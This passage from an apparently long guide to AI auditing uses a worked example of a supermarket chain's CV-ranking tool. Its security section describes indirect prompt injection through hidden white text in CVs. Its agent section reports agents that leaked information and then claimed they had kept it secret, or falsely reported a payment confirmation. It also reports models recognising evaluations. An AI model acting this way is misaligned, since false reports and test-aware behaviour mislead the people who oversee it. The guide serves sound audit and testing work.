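$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

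For 6 failures in 300, the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. Since the tool puts 30,000 applications a year below the cut-off, somewhere between about 280 and 1,290 people a year would wrongly miss a call. (If auditors ran many such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.)

The test plan set a limit of 3%. The observed rate of 2% is below it, but the interval extends well above it, so the tool has neither passed nor clearly failed. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the auditor would need roughly 1,200 applications to bring the upper end of the interval under 3%. The plan should specify in advance when the auditor may extend a test, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the interval falls below the limit will pass too many bad tools.

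### The impact ratio

The impact ratio compares how often a process selects people from different groups. The tester divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. For the ranking tool, "selected" means reaching the top quarter. In a round with 890 men and 1,110 women, suppose 267 men and 233 women get there. The rates are 30% and 21%:

$$\text{Impact ratio} = \frac{21\%}{30\%} = 0.70$$

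The ranking tool's ratio of 0.70 is below the usual benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.80. The benchmark comes from 1978 US employment guidelines, under which a lower ratio generally counted as evidence of possible discrimination. New York City's bias audit law uses the same ratio.

But one round is weak evidence. The 95% interval around this ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.81, so it just includes the benchmark. If all 20 rounds in a year had the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.68 and 0.72, and the auditor could be confident that the tool misses the benchmark.

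Small groups are much harder to test. Suppose a round includes 20 applicants from a small ethnic group, and the best-placed group has a selection rate of 30%. The ratio is 0.83 if five of the 20 get through and 0.67 if four do, so one applicant's result determines whether the tool meets the 0.80 benchmark. A perfectly fair tool would fall below 0.80 by chance in about 24% of such rounds, and a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 would pass in about 41%. Even with a whole year's 400 applicants from this group and a selection rate of 21%, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.58 to 0.85.

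It seems better to report every group with its numbers and its interval, and to say where the data can't settle the question, than to merge several minorities into one larger group. Merging makes the ratio steadier but may hide the group that the tool treats worst.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off, even when the model stays the same, which is a strong reason to test with the chain's settings. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's curve centred slightly lower, by just enough to produce the rates of 30% and 21%. If the provider ran its bias test with a cut-off that let through the top half, the ratio would be about 0.80, right at the benchmark. With the chain's cut-off, which lets through the top quarter, it is 0.70. If the chain phoned only the 50 people with the highest scores, it would be about 0.52.

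A low ratio can have different causes. Women might score lower because the tool marks down career breaks, or because the men who applied that month had more experience in shops. Comparing pairs of CVs, one with a career break and one without, can separate these explanations. Suppose that in the test of 500 pairs, only the CV without the break passes the cut-off in 58 pairs, and only the CV with the break passes in 12. In the other 430, the break makes no difference. If breaks had no effect, the 70 uneven pairs would split roughly in half, and a split as lopsided as 58 to 12 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The net loss is 46 pairs out of 500, or 9.2%, far above the 2% limit.

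Testers can make as many pairs as they like, which solves the problem of small groups. But they will only find the bias they thought to look for, and a made-up CV may signal a person's background less clearly, or more crudely, than a real one.

### Robustness, security and misuse

A robust system gives similar answers when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The tester might add spelling mistakes to a CV, reverse the order of two jobs or save the file in another format, and see whether the score changes. In the sample report on credit risk, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software altered the test data. The model lost nearly half of its correct answers, though AI Verify Foundation describes this as a drop of about 24%. Even the original 50% was no better than guessing, because the model was choosing between two answers. Testers should always look at accuracy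 and robustness together, because a ranking tool that gave every applicant the same score would be perfectly robust but useless.

Security tests check whether someone can make the system do what its owner doesn't want. For systems built on language models, a major concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) singles it out among the cybersecurity risks that came up in a four-month trial of AI agents with Google. An applicant could attack the ranking tool this way by hiding a line of white text in a CV. To test for this, the auditor adds such text to 100 CVs that normally rank low, tries several wordings, and counts how many rise above the cut-off. Other security tests would check whether an applicant can get the tool to reveal someone else's data, or whether a recruiter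 in one region can open another region's applications.

An attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defences. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. Testers hid malicious instructions in web pages and social media profiles, and some agents copied the instructions as ordinary text, so the attacks failed without the agents resisting them. The report concludes that testers need more realistic attacks.

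Misuse tests start from what legitimate users might do wrong. The chain's analysis described a regional manager using old scores to decide promotions. A tester can log in as a manager and check whether the software allows this and whether anyone would notice.

Red-teaming combines all of this. The auditor gives skilled testers a goal, such as getting an unqualified applicant onto the phone list, with a fixed amount of time and a stated level of access, and lets them choose their own methods. The testers should record both successful and failed attempts. One success proves a weakness, but 300 failures don't prove that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, because the 3/n rule needs a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Real attackers don't attack at random. They look for whatever works and repeat it, and they may have more time than the testers did. A red-team report should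 therefore state the testers' skills, time and access instead of a failure rate.

### Systems whose answers vary

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run shows only one possible result. The tester can have the ranking tool score the same 2,000 applications ten times. Suppose 440 applicants make the top 500 every time, and another 130 make it in some runs but not others. Whether a recruiter sees those 130 applications depends partly on luck. The chain could average several scores for each applicant, or show recruiters all 570.

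Lowering an agent's temperature, which makes its output less random, may not make it behave much more safely. In the joint exercise, South Korea's institute tested one agent at eleven temperature settings from 0 to 1, with five rounds at each. Seah and colleagues report no significant difference in how safely it behaved. However, the exercise's main results came from a single run for each combination of model and language, which they list as a limitation.

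An average success rate can also be misleading. If an agent completes a task correctly 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, it will get ten runs in a row right only about 35% of the time. That may be fine for an agent that drafts emails for a person to review, but less so for one that sends them itself.

### AI models as graders

Someone has to judge the outputs, and people can't read tens of thousands of them. In Singapore's pilot, the most common methods were human review and grading by a second AI model. The AI Verify Foundation considers AI graders necessary for testing at scale but wants people to design them carefully and check them against human judgement.

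In the joint exercise, people and two AI graders judged the same records of agents at work, in nine languages. Depending on the language, the larger grader disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

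Grader error does not explain all of this disagreement, because human judges sometimes disagreed with each other about the same record. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reports that the exercise took place in July 2025, and newer models may be better graders. An auditor still needs to check each grader on the task it will be used for.

Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy. Suppose the ranking tool gives recruiters a one-line reason for each score, and 50 of 1,000 reasons mention a qualification that the applicant doesn't have. A grader that approves everything would agree with human reviewers 95% of the time and catch none of the errors. The useful figures are the share of real errors that the grader catches and the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. If it catches only 60% of errors and flags none in 300 outputs, the upper bound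 on the error rate is about 1.7%, rather than the 1% that would apply if it caught every error.

To estimate these shares, people should grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. When errors are rare, the sample may contain too few, so the tester can add outputs with known errors.

The wording of the question also matters. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, broke each judgement into narrow yes-or-no questions. They asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a password one program uses to reach another) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". For the ranking tool, "Does the reason mention a qualification that isn't in the CV?" would be better than "Is the reason accurate?"

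### A complete test of AI agents

Baek and colleagues, at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested whether AI agents leak confidential information during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. They published both the design of the test and its results. Agents need a different kind of test from a ranking tool because they take actions as well as give answers. For example, an agent might write a perfect summary of a meeting and then email it to the wrong company.

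The institutes designed six tasks each, including sending welcome emails to new employees, handling refunds, booking a flight and moving software settings from a private store to a public one. In one task, an agent arranges a second meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the first. The notes mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company. The agent has to remind its colleagues of this without revealing it to the other company.

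Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some measured correctness, such as whether the invitation had the right date, and others measured safety, such as whether emails to the other company left out the internal notes. The testers kept these scores separate because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. When an agent didn't reach the risky step, the testers marked the safety criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. They also reported how often this happened, which was 19% of the time for one model in one set of tasks.

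Three large models, which the report doesn't name, attempted all 12 tasks ten times at each institute, for a total of 720 runs. The two institutes used software environments that they had built separately. A fourth model played the human user and graded the results, and people then reviewed a 10% sample of the records. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

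| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

No model was reliable. The models met between 74% and 94% of the individual correctness criteria and between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria. A typical run was competent but contained one or two mistakes, and even one mistake, such as publishing a password, can be serious.

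Agents could complete a task correctly and still act unsafely. In another task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands to know who supplies it and at what price, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In every one of Singapore's runs, models A and C met all the correctness criteria but failed at least one safety criterion. Model B was slightly less correct but met all the safety criteria.

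The agents' accounts of their work were unreliable. One agent worked out that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, included the flag in its reply anyway, and then recorded that it had kept the flag secret. Another clicked a payment button and claimed to see a confirmation, although the page still showed the payment form. It then added two flights to the user's calendar. Testers should therefore judge an agent by the record of what it did, such as the emails it sent and the files it changed.

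Some details weaken the results. With only 12 tasks, each model's score depends a lot on which tasks the institutes chose, and running each one ten times doesn't change that. In Singapore's runs of Korea's tasks, 17 of 180 runs didn't finish within the step limit, and the scores exclude them. Counting them as failures would lower model B's score from 36% to 33%. The two environments also gave different scores despite efforts to align them. The largest gap was for model B on Singapore's tasks, where it fully succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in one environment and 21 of 60 in the other. Its safety was almost the same in both, so the gap came from correctness. The environments differed in their limits on the length of a run and in how the agent talked to the simulated user, which is a good reason to record such details.

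### Testing human oversight

The chain counts its recruiters as a control, so the auditor should test their work as well as the software. The auditor can do this by planting known errors in the recruiters' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Singapore's agencies and Google used planted errors to test an AI agent that checks government websites. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the agent correctly identified dead pages, filler text and mismatched web addresses. Testing recruiters takes more care, because people work differently when they suspect a test.

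For the ranking tool, the auditor first asks a few experienced recruiters to read some applications without the scores and agree on how good each applicant is. The auditor then gives 60 of those applications the wrong rank. A strong applicant with a career break might appear in 480th place, and a weak one with a polished, AI-written CV in 10th. The auditor hides ten of the misranked applications among the 500 that recruiters see in each of six past rounds, and has other recruiters work through the rounds at their normal pace of 60 applications an hour.

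Only 2% of the 3,000 applications then have a wrong rank. A low share matters because people look harder when they keep finding errors. Using past rounds also means that no real applicant misses a phone call because of a made-up ranking, but recruiters who know that nothing is at stake may be less careful, or may try to impress. A later test in live work would be more realistic, but someone would have to remove the planted applications before anyone makes a call.

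If the recruiters correct 54 of the 60, their catch rate is 90%, with an interval from 80% to 95%. The auditor should also count unnecessary corrections. Suppose the recruiters unnecessarily changed the ranks of 300 of the other 2,940 applications. Only 54 of the 354 overrides in the log, or 15%, would have fixed a real error, so the high number of overrides would not show that the team was alert.

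The kinds of errors the auditor plants affect the result at least as much as the number. In the experiment with emissions tables, people caught most garbled figures but missed most errors that required them to understand the rules. A test with only obvious errors would therefore overstate how well the recruiters catch errors. The auditor should plant both kinds and report the results separately, using more than 30 errors of each kind because 30 would leave wide confidence intervals.

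It also helps to have a second group of recruiters judge the same applications without seeing the ranking. If they recognise 85% of the strong applicants with career breaks, and recruiters who see the ranking recognise only 55%, the ranking is probably misleading recruiters. If both groups recognise 55%, the recruiters need better training or more time, and changing the software won't be enough.

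### Test recognition and containment

A test is a good guide to behaviour after deployment only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most capable language models can often recognise an evaluation. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), about 9% of the records from one alignment test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 contained a remark that it was being tested, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. According to the same article, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

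A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Test recognition is less of a concern for a tool that scores CVs than for an agent with many ways to act, but the tester can still mix made-up CVs with real ones and check whether the model can tell them apart.

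Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Seah and colleagues tested for fraud and data leaks using only simulated tools, which made the tests less realistic. Baek and colleagues mostly used local copies of real services, cut off from the internet, so that a mistake couldn't do lasting damage. But their messaging tool posted to a real workspace, where real users could see what an agent wrote, and the agent that hallucinated a payment confirmation put its two flights in a real calendar. An agent with open access to the internet could do more damage, for example by attacking a stranger's website during a security test.

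The ranking tool's software may send emails. Before the first trial, the auditor should block outgoing messages, work on a copy of the applicant database, and agree on who can stop the test. Otherwise a real applicant could receive a rejection for a job that existed only in the test.

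## Documents, records and interviews as governance evidence

Tests show how the ranking tool behaves during the test, but not who decided to launch it, what that person knew, or whether recruiters still correct bad rankings in the week before Christmas. Suppose the test on career breaks found a net loss of 9.2% against a limit of 2%, and the supermarket chain launched the tool anyway. The head of human resources may have seen that figure and accepted it, or may have seen only a slide with the words "bias testing complete". These failures need different remedies, but the test result is the same in both cases.

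Auditors gather governance evidence from documents, records and interviews. Documents, such as policies and procedures, describe what should happen, while records, such as logs and signed approvals, are evidence of what happened. Interviews reveal how people understand their work, including the parts nobody wrote down. Records are usually the most reliable of the three if software creates them as people work and those people can't edit them later.

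### The evidence file

An auditor of the ranking tool would ask the provider and the chain for these twelve items.

| Item | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Which AI systems affect hiring, and who answers for each | It omits whatever nobody registered, such as a new feature in old software |
| Intended-use statement | What the chain bought the tool to do, and which uses it ruled out | Staff may never have read it |
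| Risk file | Which harms people had thought of, and when | Someone may have copied it from another product or written it after launch |
| Data provenance | Where the training and test data came from, and on what terms | It may cover the provider's own data but not the data behind a rented model |
| Test reports | How one version performed with particular settings | The chain may run another version, and the testers may have left out bad runs |
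| Approval record | Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what information | A signature doesn't prove that the signatory read the results |
| Human-oversight procedure | What recruiters should do about a bad ranking | Recruiters with one minute per application may be unable to follow it |
| Supplier contracts | What the chain can demand, such as notice of updates | A right that nobody has used may turn out to be worthless |
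| Change log | Which version and settings ran on a given date | It may omit changes that the supplier made remotely |
| Incident log | How staff responded when something went wrong | An empty log may mean that nobody was looking |
| Complaints and appeals | What applicants experienced, and whether complaining changed anything | Applicants who don't know that software ranked them won't complain about it |
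| Training records | Who attended a course, and when | Attendance isn't skill, and temporary staff may be missing |

Comparing pieces of evidence often reveals more than reading them one by one. Suppose the test report covers version 4.2, the head of human resources signed the approval on 3 March, and the change log shows that version 4.3 went live on 10 March. Each item looks fine by itself, but together they suggest that nobody tested or approved the version in use.

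Auditors should check the inventory early, because they can't examine a system that nobody mentions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body that writes security standards, tells auditors to obtain a full list of the models a company built or changed during the audit period and compare it with training logs and deployment software. The supermarket chain trains no models, so its auditor could compare the inventory with supplier invoices and with the list of companies that receive applicants' data.

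The number of entries also depends on what counts as one system. An audit checklist from the EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, defines an AI system as "a logic with a specific outcome", so one product may contain several systems. By that definition, the ranking tool could need separate entries for the part that scores applicants and the part that writes a one-line reason for each score.

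An approval record is most useful if it includes the results the approver saw, any conditions, and the reasons for going ahead. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, require signatories to track the key decisions in their risk management. The auditor should ask for records of refusals as well as approvals. If the approval chain has passed 30 changes without postponing or rejecting any, its approval may be a formality.

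The Code also lists what an incident record should contain, including the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the company's response, the root cause, and any related pattern, such as near misses. The aim is for companies to set up this record-keeping in advance, because the information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident. The list is intended for events such as deaths and serious cyberattacks, but most of its fields would also suit a smaller failure.

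For example, an update might make the ranking tool drop the second page of every CV for nine days. The auditor can trace this event through the whole file. The change log should show who approved the update, and the complaints may show that applicants noticed the fault before the chain did. After the repair, someone should have added the scenario to the risk file and retested the tool. A company in a hurry can easily skip that kind of retest, and the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that it was done.

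### Design and operation of controls

A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the harm when people follow it. It operates effectively if people do follow it throughout the period the audit covers. An auditor checks the design first, since people can follow a badly designed control perfectly and still miss the harm. For example, if recruiters review only the top quarter of applicants, their review can't help anyone below the cut-off, even if nobody ever skips it.

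A good design can also fail in practice. Suppose a new procedure at the chain requires recruiters to give a reason for every override and a supervisor to review the overrides each Friday. The timestamps might show that the supervisor cleared eleven weeks of overrides in one afternoon, the day before the auditor arrived.

Accountants make the same distinction when they report on service companies. Under SOC 2, an American scheme, a Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Type II reports among those an auditor should try to obtain. Even a good Type II report on the ranking tool's provider would mostly cover security and similar matters, and would provide little evidence about whether the rankings are fair.

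To audit secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors interview the people in charge, read the policies, check that the list of models is complete, and inspect a sample of models for signs that staff followed the policies. Only the last step gives direct evidence of what staff did. Where recruiters review applications as a control, an auditor can also watch them work, or repeat the control, for example by reviewing 20 of the same applications and comparing the decisions with the recruiter's.

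Some controls almost never operate, so they leave no records. For example, the head of human resources can switch off the ranking tool but may never have done so. The auditor can ask for a drill and time how long it takes before recruiters are working from an unranked list. The auditor should also ask what result would make the head of human resources use the switch, because a switch is a weak control if nobody has decided when to use it.

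### Sampling records

Suppose the chain's log contains 1,200 overrides from the past year. Before opening it, the auditor defines what counts as an exception, such as an override with no reason, no name, or no effect on the phone list. The auditor then picks 60 records at random and finds no exceptions. The formula used for clean test trials gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the exception rate at 95% confidence, or nearly 60 of the 1,200 overrides. One exception in the sample would raise the bound to 7.7%. The auditor would need about 150 records without an exception to bring it below 2%.

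Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the type of exception. If recruiters forgot to type a reason, the harm is small. If the software silently dropped the override, nearly 60 people could have missed a phone call a recruiter wanted them to get. Setting a separate limit for each type of exception therefore makes sense.

The auditor should draw the sample personally, from the whole year and every region, since 60 good records from the best-run region are not evidence about the others. The auditor may also want to add some suspicious records by hand, such as overrides made in the last hour before a deadline. These have to be reported separately, because hand-picked records can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

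Sampling the log can't reveal overrides that were never logged. To find those, the auditor selects applicants whose final rank differs from the one the software gave them and looks for a matching log entry. Neither sample reveals overrides that recruiters should have made but didn't, so the auditor also plants misranked applications to see whether recruiters correct them.

Not every control needs a sample of 60. The yearly bias test leaves one set of records, and the auditor can read all of it. An automated control should work the same way each time until someone changes the software, so the auditor can test it thoroughly once and then check the change log for alterations.

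### The Carnegie Mellon tools

Kim and colleagues offer tools for collecting and grading this kind of evidence. Their responsibility matrix lists six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, against five stages of a system's life, from the initial idea to monitoring. Each of the 30 cells holds that group's level of responsibility at that stage. (In the matrix, "deployers" are the staff who pilot a system and fit it into existing work, not the organisation that uses it.)

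The published matrix is blank because responsibilities differ between systems. An auditor of the ranking tool could fill in one copy from contracts and job descriptions and another from interviews, then look for differences. The contract might make the chain responsible for monitoring the tool while the chain's manager believes the provider does it, in which case probably nobody does.

Kim and colleagues vary their interview questions by role. *Auditing AI systems in practice* also labels its checklists by role, with tags for data engineers, security experts and privacy officers among others, but Kim and colleagues include users and the people a system affects as well. They ask everyone what their responsibility was at each stage and who should own the key decisions. They also ask leaders who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down, end-users how they turn an output into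 a decision, and affected people how the system could affect them.

Interviewees may recite the official procedure, protect a colleague or forget, and in both pilots staff turnover had left gaps in what the team knew. One user of the housing system doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. A concrete request such as "Show me the last ranking you changed" often works better than a general question such as "How do you oversee the tool?", because the auditor can compare the answer with the log. Interviewing recruiters without their manager in the room also helps.

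The maturity matrix gives each topic a process grade, based on the interviews, and an outcome grade, based on material such as data, code and documentation. Each grade is "Lagging", "Basic", "Intermediate" or "Industry-Leading". This is a simplified version of the row on governance and recourse.

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team hasn't thought about appeals, privacy, explanations or what data to collect | People have no way to appeal, privacy is inadequate, and nobody can explain a decision |
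| Basic | The team has thought about appeals, privacy and explanations, but not about the data it will collect | People can raise concerns, but staff pay little attention or the public doesn't know about it; some outputs have explanations |
| Intermediate | The team has thought about all of these, but its plans are too general to carry out as they stand | A formal, documented system exists, perhaps with gaps; most decisions have explanations |
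| Industry-Leading | The plans are detailed enough to carry out immediately | Appeals are easy to make, privacy and data handling are appropriate, and every decision has a full explanation |

The supermarket chain has an email address for complaints, but applicants don't know that software ranked them, so its outcome grade is at best Basic. If the chain wrote a detailed appeals procedure, its process grade could rise to the top level without any change in its outcome grade, and averaging the two would hide the weak outcome.

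The process column mostly grades what a team has considered, so a team that thinks carefully and then does nothing could score well. The row also combines several topics, so it isn't clear what grade a company should get if it handles appeals excellently and privacy poorly.

The outcome column, which the pilots did not test, also seems to contain a mistake. Read literally, a team that used none of people's input in modelling and testing would get the top grade for taking that input into account. The deployment entry is worded correctly, and an auditor who applied the column to a real system would probably have caught the mistake.

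### When the deployer can't see inside

The supermarket chain bought the ranking tool and can't inspect its code, its training data or the language model underneath. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each risk-management task to companies that have, or could develop, the information and ability to do it, especially those much better placed than others. It also says companies further down the supply chain should ask for information they lack. The tool's provider is better placed to explain the instructions it gives the model, and the chain to read rejected applications.

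Developers that sign the EU's Code must normally send documentation to downstream providers within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This helps the company that builds the ranking tool on a rented model. The supermarket chain only uses the finished product, so it has to secure most of what it needs in its own contract, preferably before signing, when it has the most bargaining power. It should ask for at least:

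- the exact version of the model and its instructions, with notice before either changes
- full test reports, including failed runs and the cut-off that the testers used
- a log of every score for the chain's applicants, which the chain can keep after the contract ends
- prompt warning of faults that other customers have found
- permission for an independent auditor to test the tool, and the provider's help in doing so

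A large supermarket chain can probably get most of this. A small charity that buys the same tool may have to accept the standard terms, and will depend more on its own tests.

Even without the supplier's help, the chain can run the black-box parts of the test plan, such as the pairs of CVs and the random sample of rejected applications. Scoring the same saved applications every month may also reveal an unannounced update. If a test finds a problem, the chain can stop using the tool while it waits for the provider to explain the cause.

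The chain can't easily tell from test scores whether the provider trained a model on its applicants' CVs, or whether the original training data was lawful. Its only evidence is the contract, the provider's word and perhaps another auditor's report. The auditor should label such evidence as the provider's statement, so that readers don't think the auditor checked it.

Kim and colleagues' procedure needs changes for bought-in models, according to experts they spoke to. The experts suggested adding a role for "integrators", who connect the model to the rest of the system, and skipping or replacing some stages. These changes seem sensible for the chain, whose staff can explain how they chose the cut-off but not how the model was chosen and trained.

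### Four risk responsibilities

The EU's Code is a useful model for dividing duties inside a company. It was drafted on the assumption that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, so it doesn't cover the supermarket chain, but the chain could adopt the same division fairly easily.

| Responsibility | At a large AI developer | At the supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's audit committee |
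| Ownership of the risk, including the response to incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them | The head of human resources |
| Support and monitoring of that work | An executive such as a chief risk officer | The head of compliance |
| Assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal audit, with an outside auditor for the ranking tool |

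The middle column describes an arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, but companies may divide the work differently if it suits their structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies this allocation as the part of the Code's responsibility rules that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

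Under the presumed arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. The chain currently breaks this rule because the manager who set the hourly target and the cut-off also monitors the figures. A head of compliance would have less reason to care about speed and more reason to ask about applicants whose applications nobody reads.

Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single board member, and their boards can review the arrangements periodically instead of appointing a head of audit. The provider of the ranking tool may have only ten employees, some of whom hold two of these jobs. The auditor should then identify the decisions that no second person checks.

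The Code also requires companies to give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check access to information by asking whether the head of compliance can open rejected applications without permission from human resources. The auditor can also pick one real decision, such as the last change to the cut-off, and ask all four people what they did about it. If the head of compliance first hears about the change from the auditor, the company has documented its monitoring but is not carrying it out.

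## From findings to a conclusion, and how long it holds

By this stage the auditor of the ranking tool has test results, records, interview notes and a list of findings, which range from missing paperwork to the tool marking down people with career breaks. The supermarket chain mainly wants to know whether it can use the tool. To answer that, the auditor grades the findings, judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and works out how long the answer will hold.

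### Grading the findings

A finding's grade should depend on what could happen if nobody fixed the problem: how bad the harm would be, how many people it could reach, whether anyone could undo it, and whether another control would catch the problem first. The cost of the repair should not affect the grade. AI auditors share no standard scale, but four grades are usually enough.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Consequence |
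|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm is likely or already happening, and no working control stops it | A career break costs applicants a place in a net 9.2% of pairs, against a limit of 2% | The chain stops this use until the tool passes a retest |
| Major | An important control is missing or doesn't work, but something else limits the harm | A supervisor cleared eleven weeks of overrides in one afternoon | Repair by a fixed date, with conditions on use until then |
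| Minor | An isolated lapse with little effect | One of 60 override records has no reason | Repair before the next audit |
| Observation | The tool meets the criterion, but the chain could do better | Switching to an unranked list took two hours in a drill | The chain decides |

Minor findings can add up to a more serious one. If six small lapses all happened because an hourly target gives recruiters one minute per application, the underlying finding is the target, and it is at least major.

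Inconclusive tests, such as the one on wrongly rejected applicants, belong in the report too, so that the chain doesn't count them as passes.

### When one control makes up for another

A weak control is less serious if a second one catches the same harm in time. Suppose the software loses part of the text in 4% of CVs, or 1,600 a year, when the limit is 1%. The provider adds a check that sends suspicious files to a person, and in a trial it catches 90% of damaged CVs. That would leave 160 a year, or 0.4%, so the auditor could downgrade the finding.

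But the trial might have used deliberately damaged files. If the check catches only half of the real damage, about 800 damaged CVs a year, or 2%, will still get through. A compensating control therefore needs its own test on the failures it has to catch. It must also reach the people at risk, so recruiter review is not a remedy for anyone below the cut-off.

The auditor should also count how many findings rely on the same compensating control. If six different problems are all controlled by a recruiter noticing them, all six return in a week when recruiters are too busy to check carefully.

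### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants word their conclusions according to how much work they have done. After a limited-assurance engagement, they report that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair.

Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions roughly follow this pattern. At the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, the auditor reports having "found no evidence" in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditor can report having "independently reproduced" the company's evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count work at the lowest level as an audit.

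A limited conclusion, such as "we found no evidence of missing text", should always come with the sample size. An auditor who checked 30 CVs and one who checked 3,000 could both truthfully write this, but the larger check is more reassuring.

Accountants also have standard ways to report bad news. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for a stated problem, an adverse opinion means they are not sound, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. An AI auditor needs all three, and the disclaimer is easy to forget.

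### Four overall grades

Kim and colleagues make lack of access the first of their four overall grades:

1. The auditor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. Access was adequate and the system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. Access was adequate, and the system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

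The grade comes from their maturity matrix, which has 82 ratings in the report template: one for process and one for outcome on each of 41 topics, grouped into five stages. The paper's appendix then applies this rule to each stage:

| Worst result in the stage | Grade for the stage |
|---|---|
| A topic that the auditor can't rate for lack of access | 1 |
| Lagging | 2 |
| Basic | 3 |
| Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4 |

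The lowest stage grade becomes the overall grade. A system with 81 ratings of Industry-Leading (4 points) and one of Lagging (1 point) would average 3.96 out of 4, but under this rule it gets a 2. That is the right result if the one bad rating means that nobody can switch the system off when it causes harm, because excellent documentation would not help the people being harmed.

The rule is too blunt, though, because the matrix weighs all topics equally. A team that kept no accessible record of its decisions during testing would also get a 2. With 82 ratings, even a good company is likely to fail somewhere. If each rating had a 1% chance of being Lagging, independently of the others, 56% of systems would get a 2 or lower. It would be better to grade the severity of findings first and let only critical ones decide the overall result.

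The access rule can be just as harsh. The auditor of the ranking tool can't see the rented language model's training data, so the rule, taken literally, gives the data stage a 1, and therefore the whole tool a 1, whatever the tests found. Most products built on a rented model would get the same grade unless auditors skip or replace some stages. Kim and colleagues' two pilot systems would probably have got a 1 as well, since the researchers collected no evidence about outcomes.

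An overall grade of 1 can also hide poor findings. If the tool is rated Lagging on appeals and the auditor can't access the training data, the overall grade is "inadequate access", which sounds almost neutral. The template reduces this problem by printing every stage's grade and a chart of all the ratings. Buyers should still treat a 1 as not passing, because otherwise companies with something to hide will do better by refusing access.

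### Safety cases and checklists

Grades of this kind summarise a long checklist. The alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI, notes that safety cases are used in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case for the ranking tool would start from one main claim: with the chain's settings, the tool very rarely costs a qualified applicant a phone call for a reason unrelated to the job. Three smaller claims would support it:

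- The model receives the whole CV. The evidence is the comparison of 300 CVs with the text that reached the model.
- The model ranks people on things that matter for the job. The evidence is the test with pairs of CVs.
- Recruiters catch the remaining mistakes. The evidence is the trial with misranked applications.

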